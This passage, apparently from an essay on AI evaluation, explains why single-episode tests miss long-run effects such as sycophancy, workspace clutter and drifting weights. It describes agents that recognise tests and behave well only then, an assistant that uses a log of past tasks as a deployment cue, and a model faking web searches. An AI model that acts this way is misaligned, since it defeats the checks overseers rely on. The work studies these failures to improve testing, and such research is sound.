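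The other two rows show the opposite pattern. A month after one conversation, which version people had talked to made no detectable difference, but after four weeks of conversations it did. The versions therefore grew more alike in how much people enjoyed them and less alike in how they affected people's wishes and beliefs. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned who got a warm version, but they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, so the comparison between columns is weaker than the one between versions.

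Some people came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues consider this a sign of dependence, and estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 users. They found no difference between the warm and cold versions in emotional health, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way, and none in social health. For these measures, the trial is fairly strong evidence that a month with a warm chatbot neither helps nor harms the average person. It is weaker evidence about vulnerable users, who are a small part of a general sample.

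The researchers also let some of the chatbots use the history of earlier conversations, which had little effect on most outcomes. The effects that built up over the month were mostly changes in the users, so a developer could not have removed them by clearing the chatbot's memory.

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences after single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. They estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already about a third as warm as their warmest version. Engagement and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, so developers would not prevent these effects by avoiding only the most effusive style.

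### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

The offline tests, which score a model's responses to collections of prompts, generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release thought its behavior felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. The company chose to give the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and launched the update.

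The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company, so the release reached many people within those few days.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to improve its offline and A/B tests, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. None of these commitments specifically involves following the same users for weeks.

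The episode is weak evidence of slow divergence. OpenAI at first partly blamed changes in use over time, but the problem became obvious within three days. The old and new versions behaved differently from the first conversation, and OpenAI had no test for the difference. There may also have been a slower effect, because OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

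### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Short experiments confirm that users' approval is a poor guide to this kind of behavior. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more than a less flattering one, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants who discussed topics with an AI for three or four exchanges rated an objective version as less respectful than the ordinary version or either of two flattering ones. The odds of becoming less confident in their views were about five times as high for users of the objective version as for users of the ordinary one.

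Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. For three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The researchers erased the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot could not draw on earlier ones.

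People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than people who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster among them. Since the chatbot had no memory, the growth must have come from the users. Those with the sycophantic chatbot also found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward. A developer who tested the chatbots one conversation at a time would have preferred the sycophantic version in every session.

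Over the three weeks, however, its users were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral version, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as before and felt about as understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which users judged other people. An analysis of the users' answers supports this, but the researchers did not manipulate that standard, so something else may explain the link.

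The two systems differed in the opposite direction from what users' ratings of single conversations suggested. It is less clear that the difference builds up slowly. The sycophantic chatbot's users also became relatively more inclined to seek advice from AI instead of friends and family, but that shift appeared early and then stayed about the same. The drop in satisfaction was only 0.19 points, on a measure the researchers had planned as exploratory. A trial of several months could show whether the drop grows, or fades as the appeal of the warm chatbots did.

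When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using. They tended to choose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People who preferred the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

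## What tests of single episodes can certify

Flattering chatbots, cluttered workspaces and pricing software all produced long-run results that a test of separate episodes would have missed. A short proof shows that running more episodes sometimes can't solve this problem.

### Why more fresh episodes may not help

Two policies can choose their actions with the same probabilities in every situation that either can meet within one episode from a fresh start, yet differ in any way in other situations. A situation includes all the information available to the policy, such as the user's messages, the files on disk and its own earlier steps.

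Both policies begin an episode in a situation drawn from the same fresh starts. They choose each action with the same probability, and the environment responds to each action in the same way under both, so they have the same chance of reaching any particular second situation. That situation is also on the list, so the same argument applies at every step until the episode ends. The complete record of an episode, and any score calculated from it, therefore has the same distribution under both policies.

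The Hellinger affinity between the two policies' records is 1, so over n independent episodes it is 1ⁿ = 1. Someone who starts from even odds and reads a million full transcripts still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly which policy produced them.

For the tidy and untidy office assistants, the proof covers only their scores, because a tester who opens the folder can see the untidy one's clutter after its first task. Opening the folder would not expose a third assistant, which logs each finished task and cleans up after itself until the log has 50 entries, then leaves clutter after every task. The log is empty in a fresh workspace, so in every situation that one fresh episode can reach, this assistant acts exactly like a tidy one that keeps the same log. Over 200 tasks without a reset, the third assistant solves about 140 and the tidy one solves 180. The tester could expose the difference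 in a single episode by starting from a workspace with 50 entries in the log.

### When fresh tests are enough

Single-episode tests can certify long-run behavior if later episodes never reach new situations, or if the tester can limit what happens when they do.

The simplest case is a deployment that fully resets between episodes. Suppose a company uses an unchanging model to read scanned invoices, opens a new sandbox for each one and deletes it afterward. If the results don't influence which invoices arrive next, the ten-thousandth invoice is like any invoice in the test. The expected number of errors is the tested error rate times the number of invoices.

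Resetting the software isn't enough if the people around it remember what it did. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner even though tables are empty. Trivedi and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks miss such failures because the benchmarks don't respond to the system, and they recommend tests with counterparties that adapt. The German gas stations are a real example, since margins rose only where competing stations had all adopted pricing software.

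If state does carry over, testers can start from the states that deployment will reach. The developer of a coding agent might save real workspaces after 10, 50 and 200 tasks and begin a test episode from each. The mix of starting states in the test can differ from the mix in deployment. If no starting state is more than C times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most C times the tested rate. For example, if cluttered workspaces make up 5% of the test and 60% of real use, and the test workspaces are otherwise like the real ones, C is 12. A tested failure rate of 0.1% then guarantees a rate of at most 1.2% in deployment. If the test leaves out a kind of state that deployment reaches, it can't guarantee any such limit. This may happen when a new version of the agent creates workspaces unlike any that the old version left.

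An *invariant* is a property that, if true at the start of an episode, is still true at its end. A tester who uses one doesn't need to know exactly which states will occur. For an office assistant, the invariant might be that every client file has an intact backup. Suppose that whenever an episode begins with this property, the chance of serious harm during the episode is at most 10⁻⁵ and the chance that the property no longer holds at the end is at most 10⁻⁶.

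The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a rule called the *union bound*. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that an episode either causes harm or breaks the invariant is therefore at most

10,000 × (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶) = 0.11.

The total risk of harm is at most 11%, even if harm is certain once the invariant breaks. The episodes don't have to be independent, and the workspace can change in any way that leaves the backups intact. But the guarantee weakens as the number of episodes grows, and over 100,000 episodes the sum is more than 1, so it no longer puts any limit on the risk.

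Both limits must hold for every starting state with the property, but a fresh test measures only an average over fresh states. Even for one fixed mix of states, showing that the breakage rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million episodes without a breakage, by the rule of three. It is usually more practical to enforce the invariant, for instance by keeping the backups where the assistant has no permission to delete them.

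The argument that the permissions are effective could also be wrong. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example. Someone may be 90% sure of a proof that the chance of a mishap is 10⁻⁷, but think the chance would be 10⁻² if the proof were wrong. They should put the overall chance at about 10⁻³, almost all of which comes from the 10% chance that the proof is wrong.

Fresh tests can also be good enough if each episode's effects fade. Suppose each round of the untidy assistant's clutter loses a tenth of its remaining effect with every later task, perhaps because the search tool favors recent files. The combined effect then never exceeds that of ten new rounds (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). The assistant's success rate stays above 0.9 × 0.995¹⁰, or about 86%, so its fresh-start score of 90% is at most about 4.4 points too high.

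But the tester needs at least a short sequence of episodes without resets to learn whether effects fade or grow. Similarly, the video site's developers had to deploy a retrained model before they could tell whether its predictions would settle.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

A company with records of long runs may not need to run a new policy at all. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. In its basic form, importance sampling, the analyst gives each recorded run of T steps the weight

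w = [new(a₁)/old(a₁)] × [new(a₂)/old(a₂)] × … × [new(a_T)/old(a_T)],

where new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that each policy takes the recorded action in the recorded situation. The estimate is the average of each run's score times its weight.

This estimate is correct on average because multiplying by w turns the old probability of a run into the new one. The environment responds to each action with the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel and the analyst doesn't have to know them.

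The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an old assistant asks a clarifying question at half of its steps, at random, and a new one would ask at 60%. A step with a question multiplies the weight by 1.2, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.8. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is ½ × 1.44 + ½ × 0.64 = 1.04, so the average squared weight after T steps is 1.04ᵀ. This means n runs of the old assistant give roughly as much information as n/1.04ᵀ runs of the new one.

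| Steps per run | Average squared weight | What 10,000 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6,800 new runs |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 4 |

The same kind of multiplication ruined the volatile trading agent. After 200 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.02, and a few runs with very large weights determine the estimate.

Long runs aren't always this much of an obstacle. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that chooses its own actions and can reuse what it observes at each step. It proves that the number of episodes the learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows only logarithmically with the length of an episode, if the total reward per episode has a fixed limit. But the bound also grows with roughly the fifth power of the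 number of possible states. That may be acceptable for a board with 20 positions, but an agent that can write files has far too many possible states for the bound to be useful.

Importance sampling also fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, because the analyst would have to divide by zero. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, handle this case by running the new policy briefly and predicting the rest from full-length records of other policies. In simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging, their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. Like a surrogate, this approach relies on past data, so it has no basis for prediction if the new policy leads to situations that no earlier policy reached.

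### How much reliability testing can show

Even decades of testing may not be enough to certify the most dangerous systems. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they calculate that the chance of a further t hours without a failure is

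t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer whose only evidence is that a system has run so far without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. To give even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, reaches a similar conclusion. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones appear first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

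These calculations assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate changes with time in operation, testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each moment of the mission and test it there, which takes even longer. An AI assistant that works for months without a reset poses this harder problem.

One reply is that assessors already know something about a system before they test it. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show a fatality rate of about 10⁻⁸ per mile with 95% confidence. But a self-driving car can have a simple safety subsystem that stops it, and engineers may be able to verify that subsystem by conventional methods.

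Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to use such evidence without exaggerating it. The assessor states a limited belief, such as having confidence θ that the failure probability is no more than ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the failure probability meets a looser limit p are at least

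θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

For an assessor who is 90% sure that the probability is at most 10⁻⁵, about 8,300 clean trials are enough for 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁴. Testing alone would take about 30,000. (The comparison is loose, because the first figure expresses a degree of belief and the second describes how often the test would pass a bad system.)

The saving depends on the initial 90%, which the assessor has to justify. A developer's past success supports only modest confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer with no other information should give the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 92% after ten successes.

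A system simple enough to be free of faults is a special case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% sure that a nuclear reactor's protection system contains no faults. That assessor can be at least 70% sure that no software fault will make the system fail, however long it runs. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) put more weight on this "probability of perfection" in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. A large language model is far too complex for such a claim, but the permission system that protects its backups might be simple enough.

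Littlewood and Strigini also note that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the automatic checking are right, rather than whether there were enough trials. They reject any universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Agents that can tell a test from real use

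An agent that recognizes tests may behave well only during tests. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) model this problem as a game between a developer and an agent that may have opposing aims. The developer runs tests and then decides whether to deploy the agent on one real task. An opposed agent gains R if it misbehaves in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well in deployment, and gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it.

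If the agent knows which tasks are tests, it passes them all and then misbehaves. Chen and colleagues therefore have the developer make the tests look like the real task and erase the agent's memory after each one. The agent can't tell the occasions apart, so it has to behave well with the same probability, p, on all of them. If the developer deploys it only after N perfect tests, an opposed agent can expect a payoff of

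pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p].

Behaving well every time would get the agent deployed, but at a loss. Misbehaving every time would mean it is never deployed. Its best choice is in between, at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R is 9, an opposed agent facing ten tests behaves well about 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing all ten. With fifty tests, it behaves well about 88% of the time but has only a 0.2% chance of passing them all.

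Even an opposed agent may be worth deploying if it behaves well often enough. With many tests and a pass mark just below 90%, an agent with R = 9 would choose to behave well nearly 90% of the time, including on the real task. The developer benefits if the harm from a bad action is less than nine times the gain from a good one. But the developer must commit to this rule in advance and keep to it. If the agent remembers earlier tests and the developer can't make such a commitment, tests are worthless in this model.

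The agent may notice cues that a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that running many tests will still expose an opposed agent if every cue it could receive in deployment also appears regularly in tests. Long deployments easily violate this condition. A fresh workspace never contains a log of 50 finished tasks, so an agent that finds one can conclude that it is in real use. Such an agent can behave well in every fresh test and badly later, as the third office assistant does. To prevent this, testers would have to include realistic histories in their tests.

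Chen and colleagues model only one real task and assume that the developer can judge every test action correctly. They acknowledge that this may not be possible for valuable work that takes a long time to plan and carry out.

### Simulating deployment with real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI in June 2026, describes a way to make tests more like real use. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each off after a user message. A model awaiting release then wrote the next response. Automatic graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tools, and the researchers used the resulting rates to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

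These simulations were much harder to recognize as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, 5.4% of those from real conversations, and 5.1% of those from simulated ones.

The team tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13.

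For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming no change from the previous model's rates, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

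Tests that start from real conversations begin in states that deployment reaches, but the previous model helped create those states. The small remaining error suggests that the previous model's influence mattered little for one update of a chatbot. Williams and colleagues caution that it might matter more when the new model is much more capable than the previous one.

The method also regenerates only one response per conversation, so it doesn't show how users and a new model would adapt to each other. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials, but those forecasts were for misbehavior in individual responses. A chatbot that gradually makes its users less satisfied with their friends could still go undetected. The method can also miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in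 a simulation of one million.

Agents with tools are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. A model shown a real session and a simulated one then picked out the real one only about half the time. Researchers without access to private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data.

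### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can also limit the damage from whatever their tests miss. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong. Their earlier paper, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), proposes rolling out a new system gradually, so that safe operation at one scale justifies moving to a larger one.

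Without other evidence, expanding use in stages would be slow. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started from ignorance and has seen 9,000 clean episodes should expect the next 1,000 to be clean with a probability of 90%. A developer who accepts a 10% risk of failure at each stage can therefore increase the total number of episodes by only a ninth per stage. Going from 1,000 episodes to a million takes 66 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is only 0.1%. Staging gives the developer a chance to stop and fix the system while few people are using it, though in this calculation it doesn't make failure less likely. Strong evidence from the design would permit larger stages.

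OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed, and later restored limited access.

The length of a stage matters as well as its size. A thousand people using an assistant for one day provide as many days of use as ten people using it for 100 days, but only the smaller group reaches day 100. A developer worried about fading skills or cluttered workspaces needs some early users who have used the assistant for much longer than everyone else. Ten people are too few to detect a rare failure, so a good first stage may need both a large group for a short time and a smaller one for much longer.

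### Models that keep learning after release

Even a thorough test describes only the version of the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers have usually frozen a model's weights before testing and releasing it. If the weights instead change as people use the model, the test results gradually stop applying.

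The essay gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, although nobody set out to weaken its safeguards. The results of its original refusal test then no longer describe its behavior. According to the essay, the leading models did not yet learn this way at scale as of January 2026.

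Updates to the weights are harder to undo than saved notes, since a developer can delete a harmful note but doesn't know how to remove one harmful lesson from a network. But testers can treat the two in much the same way. They can consider the changing weights carried-over state and the learning rule part of a larger, fixed policy. Restoring the tested weights every night is then a reset, and tests can start from copies of the weights saved in later months.

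The essay suggests several safeguards, including logs of what a model has learned, a separate set of fixed weights for safety behavior, and a limit on how far a model may drift before someone tests it again. If that limit applies to the total variation distance between episodes of the tested and updated models, it also limits how much the harm rate can change. For example, if the distance is at most 0.5 percentage points and the tested harm rate was 0.1%, the new rate is at most 0.6%. But detecting such a small drift takes many episodes, and the developer would have to repeat the measurement as the model keeps learning. If the model also learns from the test episodes, it may learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe.

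Old test results may keep part of their value after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. They assume 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

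Their calculation assumes the car's software stays the same. To apply it to a model that updates itself, the developer would need a new reason after every update to be 90% confident that the updated model is no worse than the tested one.
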